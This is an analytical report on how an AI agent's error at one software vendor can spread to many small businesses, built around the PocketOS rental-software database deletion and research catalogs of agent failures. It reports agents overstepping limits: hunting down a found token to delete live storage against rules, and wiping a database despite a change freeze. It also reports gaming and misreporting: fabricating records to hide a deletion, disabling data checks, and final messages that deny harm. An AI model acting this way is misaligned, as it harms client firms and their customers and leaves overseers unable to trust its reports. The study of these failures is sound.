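# How an AI agent's failure at one software vendor spreads to many small businesses

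## The software, the firms that depend on it, and the agents inside the vendor

Vertical software as a service, or vertical SaaS, is software for one trade that the seller runs on its own systems and rents to businesses over the internet. Such products exist for restaurants, law offices, car dealers and car rental firms. TechTarget's *What is vertical SaaS?* contrasts it with horizontal SaaS, which targets a broader audience (an e-mail service, for example). The vendor is the company that sells and runs the software. A client firm is a business that runs its operations on that software, and its customers are the people it serves.

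The venture capital firm a16z, using PitchBook data, counts more than 5,000 vertical SaaS companies in the United States, including Toast for restaurants, Clio for lawyers and ServiceTitan for home contractors. A single vendor may have hundreds or thousands of client firms, many of them small. Some vendors now use AI agents for part of their work. These are systems that carry out a task in steps by using tools, such as running commands, changing code or calling other services. An agent's error at a vendor can therefore harm many businesses that had no say in using the agent. Farrant reported in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) that a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a vendor of car rental software, in April 2026. Rental firms lost access to bookings and customer records in an outage of more than 30 hours.

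### What a car rental office keeps in the vendor's system

An independent car rental office might have 40 cars, a handful of staff and one main piece of software, a rental management system (RMS). Cuadrelli (2026) writes in *How Operators Will Work With Their RMS in the Age of AI* that such a system brings together reservations, fleet availability, rates, customer records, and figures on utilization and profit. The software directory SourceForge lists invoicing, rate tables, quotes, fines and vehicle tracking among the features of PocketOS. Rentsyst, another vendor, offers payments and maintenance, and shows each car's location, mileage, fuel and location history. A single system run by an outside company can therefore hold the office's bookings and payments, its customers' personal details and the locations of its cars.

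To hand over a car at 5 pm, the clerk at the rental counter needs to know whether a suitable car is back and clean, whether the customer has paid, which rate the office agreed to, and whether the license and contract are in order. *Why Bookings Are Only the Start of the Rental Day* (Antonio, 2026) describes such a pickup going wrong at 4:45. The planned car came back late, the customer's license is in a WhatsApp thread, somebody promised a special rate by phone, and the photos of the substitute car are in another app.

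Antonio wants the facts and commitments behind a rental kept together, which seems right for everyday work. But it leaves less information at the counter if the shared record disappears. A license photo in a chat thread is a fairly decent backup, even though it is badly organized. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, many of PocketOS's client firms could not work without the program.

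### Why small firms rent, and what they give up

A firm that doesn't rent its software has to buy a server, install the software, make backups, apply security fixes and find someone to call when it breaks, even on a weekend. Renting moves nearly all of that work to the vendor. A cloud computing guide from NIST, the US standards agency, lists savings in up-front costs and the provider's responsibility for the platform among the benefits of SaaS. It also lists concerns, including dependence on the network and the difficulty of moving from one SaaS provider to another. For a 40-car office, the benefits probably outweigh the concerns, since one technician's wages would far exceed a typical subscription.

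In 2025, 52.7% of enterprises in the EU paid for cloud services (software, storage or computing power that they reach over the internet), up from 17.8% in 2014, according to The Brussels Times' *EU cloud computing use surges, adoption triples in a decade*. EUbusiness reports that 58.2% paid for finance or accounting software, 45.5% for hosting the firm's database and 27.9% for software that manages customer relationships. These must be shares of the enterprises that pay for cloud services, because the same list puts e-mail at 85.2%, which is higher than the 52.7% that pay for any cloud service.

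Small firms are less likely than large ones to use cloud services and business software. In Latvia, 40.1% of small enterprises and 83.4% of large ones paid for cloud services in 2025, according to the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia. Across the EU, 41% of small enterprises used enterprise resource planning software (programs that join up accounts, orders and stock), compared with 89% of large ones. For customer-management software the figures were 25% and 65%, according to Eurostat's *Larger enterprises used more e-business apps in 2025* (2026). These figures don't separate out vertical SaaS, so they can't show how many small firms run on it, but they do suggest that small firms as a group rely on rented software no more than large ones. The difference is more likely in what a firm can fall back on when the software fails, since a large company tends to have technical staff and some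 leverage over its suppliers, while a 40-car rental office usually has neither.

What the office gives up is control, and the standard definition of the service is blunt about how much. Under SaaS, write Mell and Grance (2011), in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, the consumer does not manage or control the network, servers, operating systems or storage, "or even individual application capabilities", apart perhaps from some limited settings. For the rental office, this has consequences in three places:

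- Data. The office sees its records through screens that the vendor provides. It may be able to export a list of bookings, but a spreadsheet of bookings is not a working reservation system.
- Updates. The vendor decides when the program changes. If Tuesday's version miscalculates a deposit, the office generally has no way to go back to Monday's.
- Recovery. The vendor makes the backups and the vendor restores them. The office can telephone and wait. The vendor may in turn rent its servers and storage from a hosting provider, and then the backups may sit with a company with which the office has no contract at all.

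Renting can still be the sensible choice. A server in the back office probably breaks more often than one that professionals look after, but its failure affects only one firm. Renting replaces many small, unrelated breakdowns with rarer ones that can affect every client firm at once. Breakdowns can spread this widely because of multi-tenancy, which means serving many client firms from one shared set of programs and databases. Mell and Grance treat this kind of pooling as an essential characteristic of cloud computing, and it is a large part of why the service is cheap.

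### What agents do at a vendor

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, describe AI agents as systems that receive high-level instructions in ordinary language, form plans, and take consequential actions, such as placing orders, moving funds and modifying software, with limited or no human oversight. Inside an agent, a language model from a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI receives a task and a list of tools. The model produces a command, conventional software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to produce the next command. This loop repeats until the task is done or something stops it.

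The damage an agent can do at a vendor depends much more on the passwords and permissions it can reach than on its current task. An agent's wrong command may also run before anyone reads it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually has no effect until a person acts on it.

Agents can have three roles at a vendor. One is writing and releasing code. For example, a programmer asks for a change in how the system rounds a daily rate. The agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and, if the vendor allows it, releases the new version. An error that gets past whatever tests and human review the vendor has kept becomes part of the program that every client firm uses.

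Operating the servers and databases is a different job. The agent might restart a stalled service, move records to a larger disk or clear out storage that looks unused. Its commands act directly on the live system, with no release step in between, so a mistake takes effect within seconds. A coding agent can also do an operator's work if it finds a password with enough access, as happened at PocketOS.

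Some agents act inside the product on behalf of client firms. Cuadrelli describes rental software moving through four stages, "Ask → Analyze → Report → Act", and quotes the chief executive of the vendor Rentlysoft, who says the company is taking its own system in that direction. Carcloud already sells rental firms an agent that takes a website visitor from first inquiry to completed booking without human involvement, and firms can also let customers change or cancel reservations through it, as Auto Rental News' *CarCloud.com Creates Car Rental AI-Agent* reports. The changes go straight into the reservation system the firm already uses, according to Carcloud's *The AI agent that makes the booking*. By contrast, RentProg, which makes software for independent rental companies, has a built-in assistant that makes changes only after the user approves them. RentProg also lets client firms connect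 outside agents they choose to their rental data, with controls on which areas the agents can access and approval of their operations.

An agent inside the product normally works on one client firm's records at a time, so a single slip is small. The trouble is repetition. If every client firm has the same agent, a mistake that the agent makes systematically will turn up at all of them, except where a firm's own settings happen to prevent it. (Carcloud's buyers can adjust the business rules, for instance.)

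### Four kinds of vendor failure

An outage may be the mildest failure the rental office could face. While the service is down, the clerk cannot look up the 5 pm booking or take a payment, and the office loses business. But the records still exist, so the office can pick up where it left off when the service comes back.

Data loss outlasts the outage. The software may work again on Monday but show no bookings for August, so the office has to reconstruct them from e-mails, card receipts and whatever customers can show at the counter. One event can easily cause both an outage and data loss, and it may take days to learn whether the loss is permanent. PocketOS recovered its data two days after the deletion.

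Silently wrong data or outputs are harder to deal with because nothing prompts anyone to look. The system runs, but it shows a car as available when it is out on the road, applies last year's rates, or releases a deposit it should have held. Each hour adds transactions that rest on the error, and new backups copy it. Trout and colleagues give two examples from outside the rental trade. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honor it. A coding agent from the software company Replit, despite instructions to freeze all changes, deleted a production database and then fabricated about 4,000 records to hide the deletion. The false records are arguably worse than the deletion, because missing data is easier to notice.

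The last kind is a leak, in which outsiders obtain data that the vendor should have kept private. For a rental office, that could include license details, home addresses, payment details and a history of where people drove. The service may keep running normally, and restoring a backup doesn't help because nobody can recall the leaked copies. Trout and colleagues also describe an autonomous agent that exploited a flaw to break into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey, and could read and rewrite its database within two hours. A vendor's own agent could give outsiders the same kind of access by accident, for example by publishing a password or removing an access check that it mistook for unneeded code.

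### The chain, and three questions about it

An agent's error affects the customers of the vendor's client firms in four steps. The agent makes the error, which causes a fault in the vendor's live systems. The fault reaches all, or at least many, of the client firms, which then fail their own customers, such as a family waiting for a rental car. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in its AI incident monitor, accordingly lists both businesses and consumers as affected.

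The failure can be stopped or contained at any step. A test may catch the error, the fault may affect only one shard of the database (a portion that holds some of the client firms' data), or a client's office may have printed the next day's bookings. Estimating the danger therefore requires different kinds of evidence for different steps. Most large vendor outages so far have had causes other than agents, such as ransomware, faulty updates and human mistakes. The 2024 ransomware attack that halted CDK Global's software for car dealers helps show how a failure spreads and what it costs, but not how often agents cause one.

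People who worry about agents at vendors also tend to conflate three claims: that failures will become more frequent, that each will be larger, and that separate vendors will fail at the same time. To distinguish them with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 vendors, each with 1,000 client firms and a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year. On average, two vendors fail per year and 2,000 client firms suffer.

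If the chance rises to 4%, failures become more frequent and the average doubles to 4,000 firms. If the chance stays at 2% but each outage lasts four days instead of two, the failures change in size. Their number stays the same, but each does more harm, perhaps more than twice as much, because a small firm can run out of cash.

The example for the remaining claim keeps the 2% annual chance of failure and the two-day outage, but all 100 vendors now depend on one component, so they fail together or not at all. The average is still 2,000 firms a year, but about 49 years in 50 pass without an outage, and in the other all 100,000 firms go down at once. If the vendors were independent, even ten failures in the same year would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Each vendor is as likely to fail as before, so its own record wouldn't show the difference.

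Answering each question also requires different evidence. Estimating how often failures happen takes a count of failures and something to divide it by. Agents could become more reliable per task and still cause more failures in total because vendors give them many more tasks. The size of a failure depends on how the vendor has arranged its systems and backups, so outages with any cause are useful evidence about size.

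Whether vendors fail together depends on what they share. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, and they conclude that a defect at any one of them would hit thousands of insured businesses at once. That concentration makes a shared failure possible, but it doesn't show that agents at different vendors would make the same destructive mistake in the same week. The shared component could also be something other than a model. Carcloud's booking agent connects to six reservation systems, so a fault in the agent could reach rental offices that use any of the six.

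## How an agent's error reaches a vendor's live systems

The PocketOS deletion is a useful first case because the vendor's founder, Jer Crane, and its hosting provider both published accounts of it, and the accounts disagree on important points. The deletion happened on Friday, April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Crane described it in a long post on X, which Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society, summarized the following week.

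### One deletion call

PocketOS used Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Like most vendors, PocketOS had a live environment (production), which holds the client firms' real data, and a test environment (staging), where a change can go wrong without hurting anyone. The agent was doing a routine task in the test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that one part of the system presented a different password or key from the one another part expected. A programmer who hits this problem usually corrects a setting or asks a colleague for the right key.

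The agent instead set out to delete a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from its hosting provider, Railway. Deleting storage and creating it again can clear a bad configuration, so the step makes some sense in an environment that holds only test data. The agent needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password when a program sends commands to another company's service. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task.

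In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (the full post, which an anonymous user copied to another site), Crane explains that PocketOS had created this token only to add and remove web addresses for its services. But the token also worked for every other command that Railway's programming interface accepts, including deleting volumes. Crane writes that nobody at PocketOS knew this.

The agent then sent one request to delete the volume, which it identified by ID. Railway's interface did not ask for confirmation or warn that the volume held live data. Nine seconds later, the database with the rental firms' bookings was gone, along with the backups that PocketOS relied on, which were stored in the same volume. As far as Crane could tell, the newest copy stored anywhere else was three months old.

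PocketOS had written safety rules into the project's settings, and Cursor has its own. One of Cursor's rules, which the agent quoted afterwards, forbids destructive commands that the user has not requested. Its examples all concern git, the program that tracks versions of code, but the agent sent the deletion as an ordinary web request. A written rule is only text for the model to process, and it cannot block a request once the agent has sent it to Railway. The deletion could have been stopped if the agent had lacked a token or if Railway had refused the request.

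When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it produced a "confession" that the press covered heavily. In the informative part, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence about the cause because the model generated it after the event, in answer to an angry question.

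### Saturday morning at the rental offices

The next morning, customers arrived at rental offices to collect their cars, and the offices had no record of them. Reservations from the previous three months and new customer accounts were missing. PocketOS got the software running again by restoring the three-month-old copy, but data from around late January onward was still missing.

At an office with 40 cars, a booking made in March for that Saturday had vanished. A booking made in December was still there, but it would have appeared as it stood in January, even if the customer had since changed the dates or canceled. So the restored system was missing some bookings and probably showed others incorrectly, and the clerk had no quick way to tell which entries to trust.

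Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation e-mails and payment records at Stripe (a payments company). Client firms that had joined within the last 90 days were missing from the restored database, although Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data. On Sunday, Crane announced that the data was back. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed that the restoration took 30 minutes once the two connected, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes an apparently complete recovery. The recovered data presumably made most of the remaining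 reconstruction unnecessary, but it came too late for Saturday's pickups.

If the repair took half an hour, PocketOS spent nearly all of the disruption waiting, and it isn't clear for what. In the first post, Crane describes alerting Cooper in public within ten minutes and quotes a reply from Cooper. That is hard to reconcile with Crane's statement on Sunday that Cooper stepped in fast "the moment he found out". Either way, the length of the disruption depended on a small vendor reaching the right person at its supplier over a weekend, and the rental offices could only wait.

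### What the founder and the hosting provider dispute

Railway's account, written by its engineer Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches Crane's on the basic sequence. The agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to send a validly authenticated request to delete a volume, which Railway's API carried out immediately. If someone had deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard, the deletion would have been delayed by 48 hours, with an undo button.

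Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a token with less access. Crane writes that Railway's tokens have no limits by operation, environment or resource, and that users had been asking for such limits for years. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access: the whole account, one workspace, one project (which can be narrowed to one environment), and a separate scheme with detailed permissions for outside apps. The PocketOS token had the broadest level. Abdelwahab concedes that the screens for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

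So Crane was wrong that narrower tokens didn't exist, but part of the complaint was right. Apart from the scheme for outside apps, Railway's levels limit where a token works, not what it can do there. PocketOS wanted the token for managing web addresses, and the addresses that customers use belong to the live environment. A token confined to that environment could probably still have deleted the live database. Choosing the right level, the fix that Railway's account suggests, may therefore not have prevented this deletion.

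The other dispute is about the backups. Crane reasonably believed they were destroyed, since Railway's own documentation said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion carried over to the backups and made them "look unavailable" on the customer's screen, and Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disaster, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The recovery proves that a usable copy existed, but neither account makes clear which copy it was. Its existence didn't help PocketOS on Saturday, because the company couldn't plan around a backup that it couldn't see and that Railway hadn't confirmed.

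Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer had lost live data through the same command. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) described deleting the wrong volume while trying to fix a conflict between two. A Railway employee replied that the command deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Perhaps the employee relied on the documentation without checking for an offsite copy, or Railway may have been able to recover PocketOS's volume but not this one. The thread doesn't establish which, but it shows what a small customer could expect to hear from support that month.

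The forum post doesn't mention an agent. The user wrote "I deleted the wrong one", a mistake a person can clearly make. The dangerous command existed before the agent called it, so Cooper's description of the event as a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permitted token looks incomplete. Crane answered critics who blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access by saying "Didn't give it access, it found it". That answer is incomplete too, since someone had left the token where a program could read it.

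The agent issued the bad command, but the way the two companies' systems were set up turned it into a weekend outage for rental offices. If the token had not been on the machine, the agent would have had to stop or ask. If the interface had applied the dashboard's delay (as it now does), PocketOS could have undone the deletion on Friday afternoon. A recent backup, stored separately and controlled by PocketOS, would probably have cut the disruption to hours.

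### Four routes into the live system

The simplest way for an error to reach live systems is for an agent with more authority than its task needs to run destructive commands directly, and PocketOS is not the only example. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) studied failures that users of coding agents had reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. In one, a user asked an agent to find out why part of a program was returning an authorization error. The agent searched the user's machine for credentials, took secrets from a settings file and put them into a web request, which left them in an outside service's logs.

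That case starts the same way as the PocketOS one. An access error often means the agent shouldn't be doing what it tried, but an agent trying to finish its task may treat the error as an obstacle and look for another access key. If it does, the instruction to work in the test environment offers little protection, because a vendor's machines tend to hold plenty of keys the agent can find.

Faulty code takes longer to do harm because somebody or something has to release it first. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who told an agent to fix a live service by adding code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway. It also added a library without checking that the hosting platform could run it, then released the code before the developer had verified it. The live system crashed, and the developer had to quickly restore an earlier version.

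Some faults are harder to notice than a crash. Another agent in the same collection, assigned to fix errors about mismatched data types, stopped the errors by disabling the code that checked the data. In rental software, the disabled check might be the one that stops two customers from booking the same car. Another agent presented code as ready for live use when it contained 16 serious flaws of a kind that can let outsiders send their own commands to the database. Faults like these can get through a vendor's tests and stay in the product for weeks.

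An agent can also be wrong about which system is the live one. In July 2025, Replit's agent made this mistake and deleted a database belonging to SaaStr, a Replit customer, so the direct damage was to one firm. The agent had been told to freeze changes, but it also had live credentials and a task that seemed to require a database change. According to the published account, the deletion happened because the development work and the live site shared a database.

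Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested that explanation by rebuilding the situation offline. Their agent has to fix a broken search feature in a demonstration app. Running the app's tests recreates one of the tables in the database, and the tests use the same database as the live site, so an agent that checks its work in the normal way wipes 1,206 live records. A matched control is identical except that the tests use a temporary database. The effect of the shared database is then the difference between two probabilities:

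$$\tau = \Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{hazard present}) - \Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{hazard removed})$$

Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database. None of the 15 control sessions lost any, so τ is roughly 0.5 for this setup. The result supports the published explanation. It is also a little alarming, because running the tests is what a conscientious programmer would do.

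However, when Wang and colleagues ran the same situation through two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, neither wiped the records in three attempts, and both asked for permission because of the freeze. The products may be safer than the simple setup used for the main experiment, but three attempts are very few. An agent that failed a third of the time would still get through three attempts without a failure about 30% of the time.

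The same group built 108 of these replications from 96 incidents, with and without attackers. Five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions when the hazard was present and in at most 1% when it was absent. Differences between the replicated situations accounted for 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between the models for only 2%. If that carries over to real vendors, how a vendor sets up its databases and credentials matters far more than which of these models it uses.

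Warning signs in the environment don't seem to be enough either. The researchers examined 164 harmful sessions from two of the models. In 64 of them, the agent had already received output that showed the hazard, but it never mentioned the hazard in its own text before the harmful step.

Newer models still confuse live and test environments. In July 2026 the Russian security site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a live database it mistook for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data (Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). The PocketOS incident may belong here as well as under excessive permissions, if the agent's guess about the test environment was the real cause.

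False reports of success cause harm indirectly, by removing a check on the agent's work. The agent that broke the live service with an unsuitable library also claimed to have restored the configuration file, when the changes were still there. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, the final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. This is also a reason to distrust an agent's account of its own motives, including the PocketOS confession. If a vendor's staff read the agent's summary and not the change itself, the vendor may learn of the fault from client firms that have already spent hours working with bad data.

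### What the catalogs contain

These cases show that each route exists. To learn which routes are common, researchers have collected failures in bulk, in quite different ways.

Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues (public problem reports) from the GitHub pages of 13 AI models and coding tools. They used votes from three language models to narrow these to 789 that looked relevant, and human readers confirmed 547 as real safety failures. The readers rated 326 of these as high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. An explicit instruction was broken in 221 failures, 134 were destructive actions and 100 got around an access restriction, though one failure could count in several of these categories. Over 65% of the failures began with a request to fix a bug or set something up.

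The severity scale doesn't measure how many other businesses a failure reached. Its examples of critical failures include the loss of 3,000 lines of working code and $2,400 of wasted cloud spending. These losses are serious for a programmer, but at most vendors no client firm would notice them, so the 326 failures can't be counted as 326 outages.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) draws on 17 types of public source, from security advisories to court records, and contains 487 records from 2022 through 2026 after merging duplicates. Of these, 285 are weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, and only five of those involved real harm. Another 92 are failures that happened when nobody was attacking the system, and 87 of those did real harm.

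The paper's breakdown implies that only 38 of the 92 involve generative AI systems that took the action themselves, as at PocketOS. Most of the others involve autonomous machines in the physical world. The registry also gives each event one record regardless of the number of victims, so an outage at a thousand client firms counts the same as one person's deleted files. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in the problem looking large.

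Wang and colleagues assembled their own catalog of 72 incidents with real-world harm before building the replications. Of these incidents, 62 had no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm (32 of 72). The leading causes were acting on the wrong target (23) and taking high-impact actions without checks or limits (21). These causes fit the PocketOS and Replit incidents well.

In the registry, 34 of the 81 records of generative systems that acted and did real harm (42%) had no adversary, compared with 86% in the catalog by Wang and colleagues. This is probably because the two groups sort attacks differently. For example, Wang and colleagues put attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate category. The balance between accidents and attacks therefore depends a good deal on the rules for inclusion.

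These collections all start from a complaint or a disclosure, but *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from ordinary work. It analyzes logs of 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 projects. A language model searched the logs for moments where the developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done, and a second pass removed poorly supported cases, leaving 16,118 episodes. In 90.5% of these, the only harm was extra effort or lost trust. Another 1,361 episodes caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. Agents misreported their own work in 22.58% of the episodes.

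This picture is much milder than the GitHub one and probably closer to everyday experience. It is milder partly because developers stepped in. Among episodes that the log showed were resolved, the agent corrected course only after the developer objected in 91.49% of cases, and corrected itself in only 2.99%. A vendor that lets agents work unattended loses that protection. Developers also tend to hand larger jobs to agents they run from a command line, and 7.82% of the damaging episodes in those sessions affected outside systems, compared with 1.60% for agents built into an editor.

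Individual catalog entries can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incidents against the most detailed source they could find, corrected 76, and found two that the sources contradicted. Tom's Hardware had reported one of the two under the headline *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, but the Swedish broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. The machine-written summary of the PocketOS incident in the OECD's incident monitor reflects the founder's first account. It describes the deletion of all backups and significant data loss but doesn't mention the recovery.

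### Why none of this gives a failure rate

The catalogs count only some of the failures and don't record how many tasks agents attempted, so they don't give a failure rate. People don't file a GitHub issue when an agent moves a database without trouble, and a vendor that restores a backup after a failure may never tell anyone.

The researchers confirmed a safety failure in 547 of 16,586 problem reports, or 3.3%. This is not the share of tasks that fail, which depends on how many tasks users ran. If they ran 10 million over the period, the 547 failures would be about one in 18,000 tasks. If they ran a billion, the rate would be one in 1.8 million. If users reported only a tenth of their serious failures, both rates would be ten times higher. Al Hasan and Biswas write that they cannot estimate how likely a given task is to fail.

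Kumar and colleagues warn that the registry's counts also depend on who publishes, and that sources rarely mention safeguards that worked. In their data, 54% of records about fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% for assistants. The records about assistants are mostly researchers' disclosures, which hardly ever involve harm, so the gap is not strong evidence against autonomy. Growth in a catalog is just as hard to interpret. The number of incidents without an attacker that Wang and colleagues judged suitable for replication rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, which could reflect worse agents, more agents or more reporters looking for such stories.

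The session logs come closest to giving a failure rate, since they include work that went well. They contain 11 hard-to-reverse episodes in 20,574 sessions, or about one in 1,900. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly one in 3,700 to one in 1,000, even if every episode was labeled correctly. Labeling errors are a bigger worry, because the language model that judged the severity of damage agreed with human experts only 64% of the time. If just 1% of the 1,361 episodes labeled as easy to reverse were actually hard to reverse, the count of 11 would more than double.

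These sessions probably also differ from work at a vendor. The developers chose to publish their logs, so few of the sessions come from private company projects. Tang and colleagues could count a failure only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. They would miss an error that an agent made on Friday and nobody noticed until Monday, which is among the kinds of failure a vendor's client firms have most reason to fear.

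Laboratory tests can show how often agents make errors, because the researchers know how many times they ran the agent. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) measured how often agents doing harmless tasks take actions nobody requested, such as deleting unrelated files or wiping an old backup of credentials. They ran their benchmark of 500 scenarios on four agent products and six models, for about 7,500 runs in total, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field. Agents took unrequested actions substantially more often in products that let them proceed freely than in one that asks before continuing.

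When the instructions spelled out what the agent had authority to do, Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of the paired scenarios, compared with 17.1% when Qu and colleagues removed only that statement. The rate rose for every model they compared across products, by between 11.9 and 17.2 percentage points. A follow-up benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found overstepping in 19.51% of harmless tasks across 10,000 runs, but it used scenarios designed to draw out that behavior.

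A vendor using these benchmarks could estimate its agents' rate of overstepping at zero or at nearly one in five, depending on a sentence in the prompt. The percentages are useful for comparing products and instructions under the same conditions, but they don't predict the rate for a vendor with different tasks, prompts and permissions. Most of the overstepping they measure would never take down a live system.

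A useful failure rate for a rental office would be the number of failures that reach client firms divided by the number of tasks that agents carry out with access to a vendor's live systems. None of these studies includes either number. PocketOS would count as one failure, and the number of tasks is in the private logs of vendors and the companies that supply their agents.

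## Whether agents make vendor failures more frequent

Client firms are affected by the number of failures, which depends on how much work a vendor's agents do as well as on how often they get it wrong. A simple formula separates the two:

$$F = N \times p + M \times q$$

F is the number of failures per month. N is the number of software changes the vendor releases that month, and p is the chance that a change causes a failure. M is the number of commands that agents run directly on live systems, and q is the chance that a command causes a failure.

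Suppose a vendor releases 1,000 changes a month and 2% of them cause a failure, for a total of 20 failures a month. If agents allow its programmers to release 2,000 changes a month at the same failure rate, the vendor will have 40. It would need to halve the rate to 1% to stay at 20.

At 5,000 direct commands a month and a one-in-5,000 chance of failure, direct commands would add only one more failure a month. But the PocketOS deletion was a failure of this kind, and it did more harm than dozens of miscalculated deposits would. The formula's result also needs to be compared with how often people would have failed at the same work. If engineers used to type those 5,000 commands by hand and got one in 2,000 wrong, switching to agents would reduce failures from 2.5 a month to one.

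### A vendor that doubled its output

The best evidence on N and p comes from a vendor that rents out a platform businesses use to support their customers. With several hundred engineers, it is much larger than PocketOS. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

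Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers compared the change in developers' output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. They estimated that AI multiplied output by between about 1.5 and the full 2.09. They give a range because something else may have raised everyone's output in early 2026. At those rates, the vendor in the example would make 1,500 to 2,090 changes a month.

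The company paid for AI tools without limits, so He and colleagues regard the result as an upper bound rather than an industry average. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 but 12% in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from zero in their data. A vendor whose rental software dates from 2014 might not see much growth in N.

The measure of quality is the share of pull requests that are reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier change. At the usage levels of April 2026, reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times theirs. By this measure p fell by roughly a fifth, but the number of bad changes still went up.

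Client firms are exposed to the whole company's output, which grew 3.1 times, partly because more developers were active. If reverts kept the same ratio to other changes across the company, their total rose about 2.4 times. Part of that increase came from the company's growth, not from AI.

A revert is also a rather poor stand-in for an outage. Programmers revert changes that broke a test or that someone reconsidered, and client firms never notice. They often repair a real outage by writing a new fix, which doesn't count as a revert. Reverting a code change also can't restore the records in a deleted database. He and colleagues themselves warn that reverts miss defects and incidents.

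Bug fixes are a bit more worrying. They grew 2.6 times per developer, faster than any other type of change. This could mean that AI-written code contains more bugs, or that developers finally had time to fix old ones. Developers were more likely to open a fix within a week of an AI-written change, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by about the same amount. So developers who had just used AI were busier in general, which is some evidence against the idea that AI-written code contains more bugs.

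Code review has clearly come to rely less on people and more on programs. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Since the total number of pull requests tripled, the number that no human reviewed must have grown roughly ninefold. Automated review now covers 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%. If the review programs miss the kinds of faults that coding agents tend to make, p could rise later without any warning in the revert figures.

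Human attention has declined at other companies too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations with AI projects. Human reviewers looked at AI-assisted changes less often than at others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, they wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as reviewers had in early 2024, before agents were in use. The figure was 46% for changes without traceable AI use, so reviewers seem to have less time for everything.

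### What Google's research and industry data add

DORA, a Google research program (unrelated to the EU law with the same initials), has tracked software delivery for years and renamed its annual report the "State of AI-assisted Software Development" in 2025 (DORA, 2025). Two of its measures come close to p. RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, describes the change failure rate as the share of releases that fail, and the rework rate as the share that are unplanned and made only because of a problem in the live system.

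According to a summary in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (Sev, 2026), the 2025 report found that AI adoption is associated with higher output and less stable delivery. That would mean N and p rise together, which is worse than at the company He and colleagues studied. But the finding comes from a survey of nearly 5,000 people in technology jobs, and an association between survey answers can indicate whether p rises or falls but not its value. Since 90% of developers in the survey used AI, the comparison is also largely between heavier and lighter users.

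DORA's explanation is that AI amplifies what a team already does, well or badly, which is the theme of *AI is an Amplifier* (Harvey, 2026). The protective habits Sev lists include releasing small changes and being able to undo them reliably. If the explanation is right, a single average for all vendors isn't very informative, because p could fall at a rental-software vendor with good tests and double at a careless competitor using the same agent.

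DORA's May 2026 report on the financial return from AI predicts that productivity will drop over the first one to three months before output climbs, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about the report, gives a 242% increase in incidents per pull request, a nearly 60% increase in monthly incidents, and a change failure rate that goes from 5% to 6% after adoption.

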